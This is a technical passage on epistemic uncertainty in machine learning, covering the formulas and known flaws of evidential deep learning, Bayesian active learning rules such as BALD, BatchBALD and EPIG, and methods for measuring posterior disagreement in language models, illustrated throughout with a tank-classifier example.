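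Mutual information also has an exact formula, with no need for sampling. The average of ln p_k under a Dirichlet is ψ(α_k) − ψ(S), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Weighting the density by p_k raises α_k by one, so the average of p_k ln p_k is (α_k / S) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1)]. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the mean gives

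I = (1 / ln 2) × sum over k of (α_k / S) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1) − ln(α_k / S)]

in bits. For whole numbers, the difference between two digamma values is a sum of fractions. For Beta(1, 1), ψ(3) − ψ(2) is 1/2, and ln 2 − 1/2 is 0.193 natural units, or 0.28 bits. For Beta(10, 10), the sum runs from 1/11 to 1/20 and comes to 0.669, which leaves 0.024 natural units, or 0.035 bits.

Sensoy's network cannot output negative evidence, so its Dirichlet parameters are never below 1. With two labels, its mutual information therefore cannot exceed 0.28 bits, the value for the uniform belief. The two tank rules that give the US tank in sunshine probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have 0.71 bits, so the network cannot represent their full conflict. A Beta distribution concentrates near both 0 and 1 only if both its parameters are below 1. For example, Beta(0.12, 0.12) has almost the same mean and variance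 as the two rules, and its mutual information is 0.77 bits.

### Four ways to produce the distribution

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) wanted to separate uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs from uncertainty about the weights. Their prior network sets each Dirichlet parameter to the exponential of one output, so its mean prediction is the same as an ordinary classifier's. Adding 3 to every output multiplies all the parameters by about 20 but leaves the mean unchanged, so ordinary training does not determine their sum, S.

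They therefore give the network explicit targets. For training examples, the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the correct label. For a second set of out-of-distribution inputs, it is the flat Dirichlet with every parameter at 1. Somebody has to choose this second set in advance. In the tank case, it would have to include a US tank in sunshine or something similar.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) explains that the original loss also has trouble with noisy labels. Suppose people label half of the blurred tanks "US" and half "Soviet", and the targets are Beta(101, 1) and Beta(1, 101). The loss fits a single Dirichlet to the mixture of these targets. The best fit is roughly Beta(0.2, 0.2), which has 0.66 bits of mutual information, so by this measure the blurred tank looks almost like the tank in sunshine. A later version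 of the loss avoids this by reversing the KL divergence.

Sensoy and colleagues use no unfamiliar inputs. They average the squared error over the Dirichlet, which gives

loss = sum over k of [(y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)]

where m_k is the mean probability of label k, and y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. A penalty for evidence in favour of wrong labels phases in over the first ten passes through the data. In one demonstration, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, with high confidence, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose from about 50 degrees.

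In both methods, the network can output any value for an input unlike its training data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, instead derive the parameters from the density of the training data:

α_k(x) = 1 + N_k × (density of x's features among training examples with label k)

where N_k is the number of training examples with label k. Far from all the data, the densities approach zero and the output approaches the uniform belief. The method needs no unfamiliar training inputs, but it is as vulnerable to feature collapse as deep kernel learning, and could then give the US tank in sunshine a high count for "Soviet".

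For numerical outcomes, the network in *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve. The prediction is γ. The expected noise variance is β / (α − 1), and dividing it by ν gives the variance of the mean, as if the network had averaged ν measurements. If the expected noise variance for the distance to a tank is 400 and ν is 4, the variance of the mean is 100, a standard deviation of 10 metres. A penalty multiplies the prediction error by 2ν + α, so confident errors are penalized more. Amini and colleagues say a main limitation is that the strength of this penalty is hard to tune.

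### Why labels do not determine the spread

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) divides evidential methods into two groups. Some apply the loss to the mean prediction and others average the loss over all possible predictions, but both fail without a penalty.

If the loss applies only to the mean, distributions with the same mean have the same loss. Beta(1, 1), Beta(10, 10) and Beta(100, 100) have mutual information of 0.28, 0.035 and 0.0036 bits respectively, but all three give each label a probability of one half, so their losses are equal whatever the labels are.

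Evidential regression has the same defect. Its likelihood depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν) / ν. With α at 2, outputs of ν = 1 and β = 1 give a noise variance of 1 and a variance of 1 for the mean, while ν = 4 and β = 1.6 give 1.6 and 0.4. The total is 2 in both cases and the fit is identical, so the data cannot determine how the total divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. When Jürgens and colleagues trained an evidential classifier 40 times on the same examples, changing only the starting weights, the parameters of its Beta distribution varied widely between runs.

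If the method averages the losses instead, the best distribution is a single point. Let p be the probability of "US", and let y be 1 if the label is "US" and 0 otherwise. Then

average of (y − p)² = (y − mean of p)² + variance of p

Collapsing the distribution to its mean removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so any spread increases the loss. The logarithmic loss has the same property because it is convex, so the loss at the average prediction is never above the average loss. A learner that has seen two heads in three tosses minimizes its loss by reporting complete certainty that the coin's bias is 2/3.

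*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that this happens at every sample size. In practice, training approaches the point slowly. Jürgens and colleagues found that the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

A short argument extends the problem to any loss computed from one label at a time. Suppose a learner holds a second-order belief with mean m and reports a distribution R, which may differ from its belief. The loss it expects is

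sum over y of m(y) × L(R, y)

Only the mean of the belief appears in this formula. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both have mean 1/2, so the expected loss of every report is the same under either belief. No loss can therefore make the true belief the unique best report in both cases.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, aim for a stronger result. A loss is proper if no report ever has a lower expected loss than an honest one. They argue that no reasonable second-order loss is proper, and show that the evidential regression loss meets one of their conditions for failure because it is lower for a broad distribution than even for certainty about the true bell curve.

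Part of their theorem for classification is too strong as stated. It rules out proper continuous losses that rank reports by the mean probability of the observed label, but with two labels, squared error on the mean is such a loss. An honest report minimises it, as does every other report with the same mean. This exception does not help evidential learning, because the loss ignores the report's spread.

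Tests based on single labels have the same limitation. Hoarau (2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration in *Can we trust our models?*. Across all inputs for which a model outputs the same second-order distribution, the criterion requires the average squared distance between the possible predictions and the true label frequency to equal the variance of the predictions. But that average always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the criterion only tests whether the mean is right. For a fair coin, both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) pass because both have a mean of 1/2.

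### A spread set by the penalty

Most evidential methods prevent the collapse to a point by adding a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet. Take the averaged logarithmic loss and an input whose true label probabilities are η_k. The distribution that minimises the total has a density proportional to the product of p_k^(η_k / λ), which is a Dirichlet with

α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

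A learner that started from the uniform belief and saw 1/λ labels in the true proportions would have exactly this posterior. For the blurred tank, where η is one half for each label, the result is as follows.

| λ | Implied number of labels | Best distribution | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.20 bits |
| 0.1 | 10 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.058 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.007 bits |

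The formula does not include the size of the training set, N. In ordinary Bayesian learning, N examples contribute N likelihood terms but share one prior, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. Evidential training adds a penalty for every example, so the balance between the data and the penalty stays the same as N grows. Training on a million blurred images of tanks would produce the same reported uncertainty as training on a thousand, provided the network fits the target in both cases.

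Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that, apart from the use of unfamiliar inputs, the same loss underlies the reversed prior network, the posterior network and a third method derived from variational inference, although the three are justified differently. In their experiments on real data, test accuracy rose with the number of training examples while average mutual information hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with the training setting λ, although label noise cannot depend on it.

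Bengs and colleagues also studied penalties in their 2022 paper, arguing that a strong penalty keeps the spread from vanishing as data accumulate and that a weak one leaves no spread at all. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point to zero, when it is minus infinity. With the error corrected, the claim about weak penalties fails, and the claim about strong penalties extends to every λ above zero, because the formula gives a permanent spread for all such values.

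A simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict this. With λ at 1, the entropy of the learned belief about a fair coin fell from 8.19 bits after 100 tosses to 3.22 after 100,000. A uniform belief has 9.97 bits. The simulation appears to have applied one penalty to the whole data set rather than one to each toss, because with λ at 10 and 1,000 tosses the entropy is again 8.19 bits, as it would be if only the ratio of λ to the number of tosses mattered. Using a single penalty is close to ordinary Bayesian learning, in which uncertainty does shrink with more data.

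Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", in which λ determines the total uncertainty over the training examples. They compare the learned spread with how much an ordinary network's prediction would vary if it were trained repeatedly on fresh data sets of the same size. In their simulation, the probability of a positive label varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9, and they retrained the ordinary network 100 times to estimate this reference spread. The evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from the reference at 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, particularly where there were no data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 made little difference to the gap.

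The reference can also miss an ambiguity, for the same reason that Jain and Bates's reweighting can. Fresh tank pictures from the same two days would not distinguish between the two rules. If training always led to the brightness rule, an evidential network that matched the reference perfectly would miss the conflict between them.

### Repairs to the penalty

Unlike the penalty in the formula, Sensoy's leaves out evidence for the correct label, so nothing limits that evidence when the labels are free of noise. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and Du, 2026) identifies this as a cause of overconfidence and derives a new objective from variational inference that keeps the evidence from growing too large. Limiting the evidence prevents extreme confidence, but it does not by itself make the count reflect how many relevant examples the network has seen.

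Fixing S at a constant value prevents overconfidence, but the network can then no longer assign more epistemic uncertainty to one input than to another. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) proposes a related compromise that pulls each input's S towards an average that the network learns for the whole data set, leaving some room for variation.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that earlier methods rest on heuristic interpretations of epistemic uncertainty. It bases its objective on possibility theory, which grades how plausible each option is without requiring the grades to sum to one, and then approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution.

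### Ranking inputs

Many applications only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains why evidential methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Their theorems concern the size of the reported uncertainty, and a network can report the wrong amount of uncertainty for every input while still ranking a photograph of a house number as more uncertain than one of a familiar object.

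Shen and colleagues give a more specific explanation. With a small λ, training pushes S towards a large value on familiar inputs, and some methods also push it towards K on unfamiliar ones. Existing detectors based on energy models train a network's total output in almost the same way, but the result is not called epistemic uncertainty. In their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. At 0.0001, the target for a familiar photograph implies 10,000 labels, which helps separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs but is unrelated to the number of labels collected.

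*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional effect of the prior and the penalty. This is a reasonable goal, but the penalty applies only to training inputs unless the method adds unfamiliar ones, so the network's output elsewhere depends on how it generalises. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly list overconfidence far from the data as a weakness of versions that use neither density nor unfamiliar inputs. They rate the family between medium and high for detection, where "high" means comparable to deep ensembles, and note that it requires training and running only one network.

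Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage on real images from training on unfamiliar inputs or from posterior networks, which use density to try to address that weakness. The density models did poorly even with a moderate number of features, and the methods trained on unfamiliar inputs were sensitive to the choice of architecture.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses clicks to estimate how relevant search results are, treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It combines an entropy penalty with early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so its spread depends partly on when training stops.

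### Distillation and repeated labels

The theorems about losses assume that the network learns from labels. Distillation avoids this assumption by training the network to imitate a set of predictions. In *Regression Prior Networks*, Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) use distillation to compress an ensemble for numerical outcomes into one network while retaining the ensemble's measures of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues propose a three-step version.

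1. Train several ordinary classifiers on different random subsets of the training data.
2. Run all of them on each training input and keep their predicted probabilities.
3. Train one evidential network to output a Dirichlet under which those predictions are probable.

The spread now measures how much the predictions vary between classifiers. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this version and an earlier one that distils an ordinary ensemble outperformed the other evidential methods, most clearly on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The new version's uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. Training takes as much computation as training the ensemble, but each later prediction takes one run.

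For the tank ambiguity, the training pictures are not enough for the second step, distillation. Even if the ensemble contains both rules, its members agree on all of these pictures, so the evidential network gets no examples of the disagreement it should reproduce. Like function-space repulsion, distillation needs some unlabelled pictures on which the rules conflict.

Collecting several labels for each input is another way around the theorems, because pairs of labels carry some information about the spread of the second-order distribution. Bengs and colleagues wrote in 2023 that learning such a distribution would take observed label probabilities, and that a sample of these cannot exist because each input has one fixed set of true probabilities. They concluded that such learning must be Bayesian and start from a prior. But two labels for the same input agree with probability 0.67 under Beta(1,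 1), 0.52 under Beta(10, 10), and 0.5 if the label probability is known to be one half, so their agreement rate does depend on the spread.

A network that cannot tell certain pictures apart must give them all the same output, here a distribution over the probability of "US". If two people agree about each picture but label half of the pictures "US" and half "Soviet", the true probabilities vary within the group, so the distribution should be wide. If they disagree about every picture, it should be narrow and centred on one half. Higher-order calibration makes this idea precise. But for the twenty tank pictures, a second set of labels would only repeat the first, so both rules would still fit.

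## Choosing which labels to ask for

Unlabelled pictures are often plentiful, but labelling them takes people's time. Active learning uses the model to choose which inputs people label. One rule, BALD, selects the inputs with the highest mutual information, and experiments since 2011 have tested whether labels for those inputs help most.

### The BALD loop

The learner starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs.

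1. Train the model on the labelled set.
2. Draw sample models from the approximate posterior, for example by applying random dropout masks.
3. Use the samples to estimate the mutual information for every input in the pool.
4. Ask a person to label the input with the highest value, or the top few.
5. Move the newly labelled inputs to the training set and return to step 1, until the budget for labels runs out.

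The loop looks only one round ahead. Finding the best complete set of questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. However, Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that choosing one step at a time can come close to the best set. Step 3 can take most of the computing time, so *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for language models that also process images, scores only 1,000 randomly chosen inputs per round and asks about the ten that score highest.

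If the learner used predictive entropy in step 3, it would waste questions on noise. Suppose the type rule has a weight of 0.6 and gives the US tank in sunshine a 0.95 probability of being American, while the brightness rule has a weight of 0.4 and gives it 0.05. The average prediction is 0.59, which has an entropy of 0.98 bits. A blurred tank in middling light has an entropy of 1 bit, so the learner would ask about every blurred tank before the tank in sunshine. The answers would not change the weights of the rules, so the ranking would stay the same from round to round. Mutual information reverses the order, because it is 0.69 bits for the tank in sunshine and zero for the blurred ones.

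### Experiments from 2011 to 2019

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian process classifiers on three artificial data sets and eight real ones. They counted the labels each rule needed to reach 97.5% of the performance that labelling the whole pool would give. On average, all the other rules needed more labels than BALD. The next-best rule, which estimates how much each label would reduce future classification errors, needed a median of 1.4 more labels. It also took much more computation and had access to the test inputs.

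The choice of approximate posterior had a large effect. On a cancer data set, Houlsby and colleagues compared the question the program chose with the most informative one available. The chosen question gave 7.5% less information when the program used expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior iteratively, and 42% less when it used the Laplace approximation.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) extended the method to neural networks with dropout. The network started with 20 labelled handwritten digits and acquired ten more per round. The table gives the number of digits it acquired before its test error fell to 10% and to 5%, averaged over three runs.

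| Rule | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 40% as many labels as random choice to reach 5% error. Variation ratios, which picks the input whose most probable label has the lowest average probability, needed even fewer. Predictive entropy nearly matched BALD, and after 1,000 labels its error was slightly lower, at 1.74% against 1.80%. Clean images of digits probably include few cases like the blurred tank, where BALD and predictive entropy would choose differently.

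Gal and colleagues also ran the rules with a single fixed network, which learned more slowly. For BALD, this comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the dropout posterior. A single fixed network gives only one prediction per image, so the mutual information is zero for every image and the ranking is arbitrary.

Their second task was to recognise melanoma in 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. The network started with 100 labelled photographs and acquired 100 per round. On both random test splits, BALD improved faster than random choice and found more of the malignant lesions. After four rounds, the network trained on BALD's choices did better than one trained on all the available photographs. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD avoided photographs with unreliable labels. The higher share of malignant lesions in its training set could also explain the result.

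*Galaxy Zoo* (Walmsley, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applied BALD to a project in which volunteers describe galaxies. About 40 volunteers judge whether each galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc, so the label is a count of votes. The network predicts the probability that a typical volunteer answers "smooth", which gives a binomial distribution over the count. Mutual information measures how much these distributions differ between dropout masks.

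Walmsley and colleagues simulated the process with votes from an earlier survey, starting with 256 random galaxies and adding 128 per round. Where BALD's advantage was greatest, it needed 256 new galaxies to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 640. On a harder question, whether a galaxy has a central bar, BALD needed 1,280 and random choice needed 2,048. The advantage disappeared after about 3,000 galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for the second. BALD selected more of the featured and barred galaxies, which are rarer in the catalogue, so part of its gain may have come from a better balance of classes.

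### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, BALD is often only slightly better than random choice, and other rules do better. The table gives test accuracy (%) from one experiment in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025). Least confidence ranks inputs the same way as variation ratios. Margin sampling picks inputs whose two most probable labels have similar probabilities, and Cluster-Margin spreads such choices over groups of similar inputs. BADGE picks inputs that would each change the network strongly, but in different ways from one another.

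| Rule | A quarter of the budget | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| BALD | 54.4 | 62.8 |
| Least confidence | 54.5 | 63.4 |
| Margin sampling | 54.8 | 63.4 |
| Cluster-Margin | 55.4 | 64.3 |
| BADGE | 55.8 | 64.6 |

BADGE reached 63.1% with three quarters of the budget, more than BALD reached with the full budget. The two best rules avoid selecting similar inputs in the same round.

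No ranking of selection rules holds for every data set. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), predictive entropy was among the weaker rules on newsgroup posts but often helped on a data set of numerical records. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that any such rule can match random choice or do worse when the learner starts with very few labels, asks in large batches or faces a shift in the data. It cites a comparison of seven rules for labelling environmental recordings, in which margin sampling was the only one that never beat random choice.

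### Near copies in one batch

Retraining after every label takes too long for a large network, so most programs ask about several inputs at once. Taking the inputs with the highest individual scores can fill the batch with near copies. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, instead score the batch as a whole, by the mutual information between all its labels and the parameters:

I(y₁, …, y_b; θ | x₁, …, x_b, D) = H(y₁, …, y_b | x₁, …, x_b, D) − sum over i of average over θ of H(y_i | x_i, θ)

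Suppose the pool contains the US tank in sunshine, a near copy of that picture, and an infrared picture of another tank. The type rule and the brightness rule are again equally probable. For each of the first two pictures, the type rule gives a probability of 0.95 and the brightness rule gives 0.05. Neither rule applies to infrared pictures, for which the learner has two other equally probable rules that give 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares two possible batches, in bits.

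| Batch | Sum of individual scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in sunshine and its near copy | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| Tank in sunshine and infrared picture | 1.24 | 1.24 |

BALD chooses the near copies because adding their scores counts the same information twice. Once the learner has the first label, the copy's label adds only 0.17 bits, while the label for the infrared picture adds 0.53 bits. BatchBALD therefore chooses the infrared picture.

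Scoring every possible batch would take too long, so the program adds inputs one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the resulting batch has at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest possible joint score. A batch of ten digits has ten billion possible label combinations, so after roughly the first four inputs the program estimates the joint entropy from 10,000 sampled combinations.

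On handwritten digits with three slightly different copies of each image, BALD did worse than random choice with batches of ten, while BatchBALD handled the copies well. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. On a set of letters and digits with 47 classes, BatchBALD beat both BALD and random choice. BALD could not beat random choice there even with batches of five, because it selected too few examples from some classes.

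Adding randomness is a simpler remedy. PowerBALD draws the batch at random, favoring inputs with higher scores. In *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025), it outperformed choosing the highest-scoring inputs on all six text and image data sets, by 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points. On five tabular data sets, the difference was always below one point.

*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2024) shows that BatchBALD can still choose the same input twice because of noise. If the two tank rules gave 0.7 and 0.3, one label for the tank in sunshine would provide 0.119 bits and a second would add 0.100, so the formula would hardly penalise the repetition. That small penalty is correct if the second label is an independent answer, as with two Galaxy Zoo volunteers, but too small if whatever misled the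 first person would mislead the second in the same way.

Ober and colleagues propose scoring a batch by how widely the predicted probabilities vary across hypotheses and how independently they vary between inputs, so an exact copy of an input already in the batch adds nothing to the score. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this method was slightly more accurate than BatchBALD even when choosing one input at a time, and much faster with larger batches.

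### Information about useful predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that information about parameters may not help with the predictions a user needs. In their extreme example, which uses a Gaussian process, the user needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but the learner measures the function at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the measurements give unlimited information about the function as a whole, while the information they give about its values between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

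Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reveal about the labels of inputs that matter:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* of I(y; y\* | x, x\*, D)

Here x\* is an input drawn at random from those the user wants to classify, y\* is its label, and I is the mutual information between the two labels.

In the batch example, suppose the user will classify only daylight pictures, and the two tank rules conflict on one in ten of them. The picture of the tank in sunshine has an EPIG of 0.055 bits, because its label provides 0.547 bits about the label of another picture on which the rules conflict and nothing about pictures on which they agree. The infrared picture has an EPIG of zero, although its BALD score is 0.53.

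*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) expresses the difference as a sum. If T groups together all the models that make the same predictions on the inputs that matter, then

I(y; θ | x, D) = I(y; T | x, D) + I(y; θ | T, x, D)

The last term is information that only distinguishes models within a group, and it makes up the whole score for the infrared picture. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives BALD and EPIG from one general formula. The user specifies what to learn about and how to measure the loss from remaining uncertain about it.

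Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the rules on an artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs and 50 labels, repeating each test 100 times. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting extreme inputs. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, since larger pools contained more of these inputs, even though every pool came from the same distribution as the test data. EPIG did not have this problem.

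On telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG matched or beat BALD with both random forests and dropout networks. Another experiment used three versions of the handwritten digits. The first was balanced. In the second, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as the digits 0 to 4. In the third, the user only wanted to distinguish 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and any other digit was labelled "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random choice on all three, by the widest margin on the third. It did so even when the program drew its target inputs from the pool, with no information about which ones the user cared about.

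EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification because it compares each candidate with many target inputs. Its scores also depend on which targets are chosen. If all the targets resemble the tank training pictures, the two rules agree on every target, and the tank in sunshine gets a score of zero. A user who worries about rare ambiguous cases has to include some among the targets.

### Preference queries

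Sometimes people can compare two items more easily than they can score either one. Houlsby and colleagues turn such comparisons into a classification problem. Each item u has an unknown score f(u), and after rescaling, the probability that a person prefers u to v is

p(u preferred to v) = Φ(f(u) − f(v))

If f has a Gaussian process prior, so does the difference g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). BALD then uses the same formula as for a Gaussian process classifier, with the posterior mean and variance of g. Suppose the scores of two items have the same mean and each has a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 0.2 and a comparison provides 0.08 bits. If the scores are independent, the variance of the difference is 2 and a comparison provides 0.41 bits. BALD therefore favors pairs whose relative order cannot be inferred from the items' similarity.

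In tests on three data sets, BALD learned preferences faster than random choice overall, though on one data set it did poorly for the first few questions. Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing the first few at random. BALD also suits language models, whose developers often collect judgements of which of two responses is better. Given several sampled models of those judgements, BALD would select pairs that different models confidently rank in opposite orders.

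### Ambiguities that active learning can miss

BALD's successes show that labeling the inputs it selects can raise average accuracy faster than labeling random ones. This requires high-scoring inputs to be useful often enough. An ambiguity detector must also avoid giving low scores to inputs whose labels the training data don't settle, and a learning curve barely tests that.

Good learning curves don't require accurate estimates of mutual information either. Kirsch and colleagues used the same dropout masks for every input when they ran BatchBALD, but let the masks vary for BALD because the added noise usually improved its results. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD chose better labels to request than predictive entropy did, even where it was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. Failures can be easier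 to interpret. On the Naval data set, for example, comparison with exact inference suggested that the approximations caused the failure.

Suppose the tank rules conflict on 1% of the pool, but every sampled network sorts by brightness. The mutual information is then near zero for those pictures, and BALD will select almost any other picture first. A hundred pictures chosen at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Its label would contradict a confident prediction and expose the problem, so labeling a few random pictures in each round is a useful safeguard. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) raises a related concern that, in searches for rare documents, a biased initial set may distort the predicted probabilities BALD relies on.

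If the whole pool comes from the same two days as the training pictures, no method of choosing labels can find the ambiguity. The brightness rule would also pass any test on pictures from those days. For a direct test, researchers could train a model on data that fit two known rules and add to the pool a few inputs on which the rules conflict. They would then record how soon the model selects one of these inputs for labeling, and how confident it is about the others until then. The experiments with copied and irrelevant digits also added known difficulties to the pool, but did not include a conflict between two rules that fit the training data equally well.

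## Posterior disagreement in language models

A tank classifier chooses between two labels, so comparing its sampled networks takes only arithmetic on two probabilities. A language model answers in sentences, and differently worded sentences may give the same answer, so anyone measuring disagreement has to decide which answers count as the same. It also has billions of weights, and few people can afford to train even five copies, so they also have to choose something to vary in place of the parameters.

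### Answers with the same meaning

Most methods group sampled answers by meaning before they measure anything. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, sample 30 answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" then count as one answer. The probability of a group c is the total probability of its answers, rescaled so that the groups sum to one. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

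semantic entropy = − sum over c of p(c | x) × log₂ p(c | x)

Suppose a model gives ten equally probable answers, all worded differently, six with one date and four with another. Counting each wording separately gives 3.3 bits of entropy, but grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.97.

Semantic entropy measures the total spread of one model's answers. One model is a single hypothesis, so semantic entropy can't measure disagreement between hypotheses. It is also zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes this its main objection to current methods, arguing that they measure consistency rather than correctness.

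Calculating mutual information requires several versions of the model. Sorting all their answers into the same groups makes it possible to compare the versions' probabilities for those groups, just as one would compare the label probabilities of sampled classifiers. The methods below differ mainly in what they vary to produce the versions.

### Varying the weights

A low-rank adapter keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction. For one weight matrix W₀,

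W = W₀ + UV

where U is tall and narrow and V is short and wide. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 8, U and V together hold 65,536, few enough for the Laplace approximation or variational inference, which work on the adapters' numbers just as they do on the weights of a smaller network. In both cases, the program draws several adapters, runs the question through each, and computes the mutual information.

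Every sampled model has the same original weights, so this posterior represents only uncertainty about the adapter weights given the fine-tuning data. If the original model learned a mistake that the fine-tuning data do not contradict, every sampled model may repeat it.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid both sampling and retraining. They compute the gradient g, which lists how much the probability of an answer changes with a small change in each weight. If the weights have covariance Σ around their trained values, then

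variance of p(y | x, θ) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

Estimating Σ requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent. The variance is then proportional to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. This squared length estimates the epistemic part of label-wise variance, not mutual information. For an answer of several words, Grünefeld and colleagues use the gradient of the average probability of its tokens, the units of text the model produces one at a time.

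They defend the assumption by showing that a covariance estimated from the wrong data can be worse than none. A covariance estimated from newsgroup posts on a single topic made the model look too certain about that topic. On small classification problems, the rank correlation between ‖g‖² and the results of near-exact sampling ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

An ambiguity detector, however, needs the covariance. In the two-weight tank model, the gradient of the score is (1, 1) for a US tank under cloud and (1, −1) for a US tank in sunshine. Both gradients have a squared length of 2, so the approximation gives the two pictures the same uncertainty, but their exact standard deviations after twenty training pictures are 0.02 and 1.41. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that data determine only a small share of the directions in a very large network, so assuming equal uncertainty is nearly right for the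 rest. But answers to familiar questions probably depend mostly on the directions that the data determine.

They also tested whether the scores could pick out wrong answers from four language models. Chance performance is 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, ‖g‖² scored 0.52, while asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.69. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, ‖g‖² scored 0.55. Combining it with an aleatoric estimate, p(1 − p), gave the best result on that set, 0.63, but the aleatoric estimate alone scored 0.60.

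### Varying the question

A language model's sampled answers can have the same distribution whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A model that can read the table but doesn't know which year the user means might give each figure half the time. If the user instead names the year but supplies no table, and the model's training has left it with two equally probable figures, it also gives each figure half the time. The semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases, and no other calculation on the same answer probabilities can distinguish them.

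Adding information to the question does separate them. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications C of a question x, such as "for 2018", and then answer each clarified version. They split the entropy of the average answer Y as follows:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average over C of H(Y | x, C)

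When the question omits the year, each clarification determines the figure, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero. When the figure is unknown, clarifying the question does not reduce the uncertainty, so the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit.

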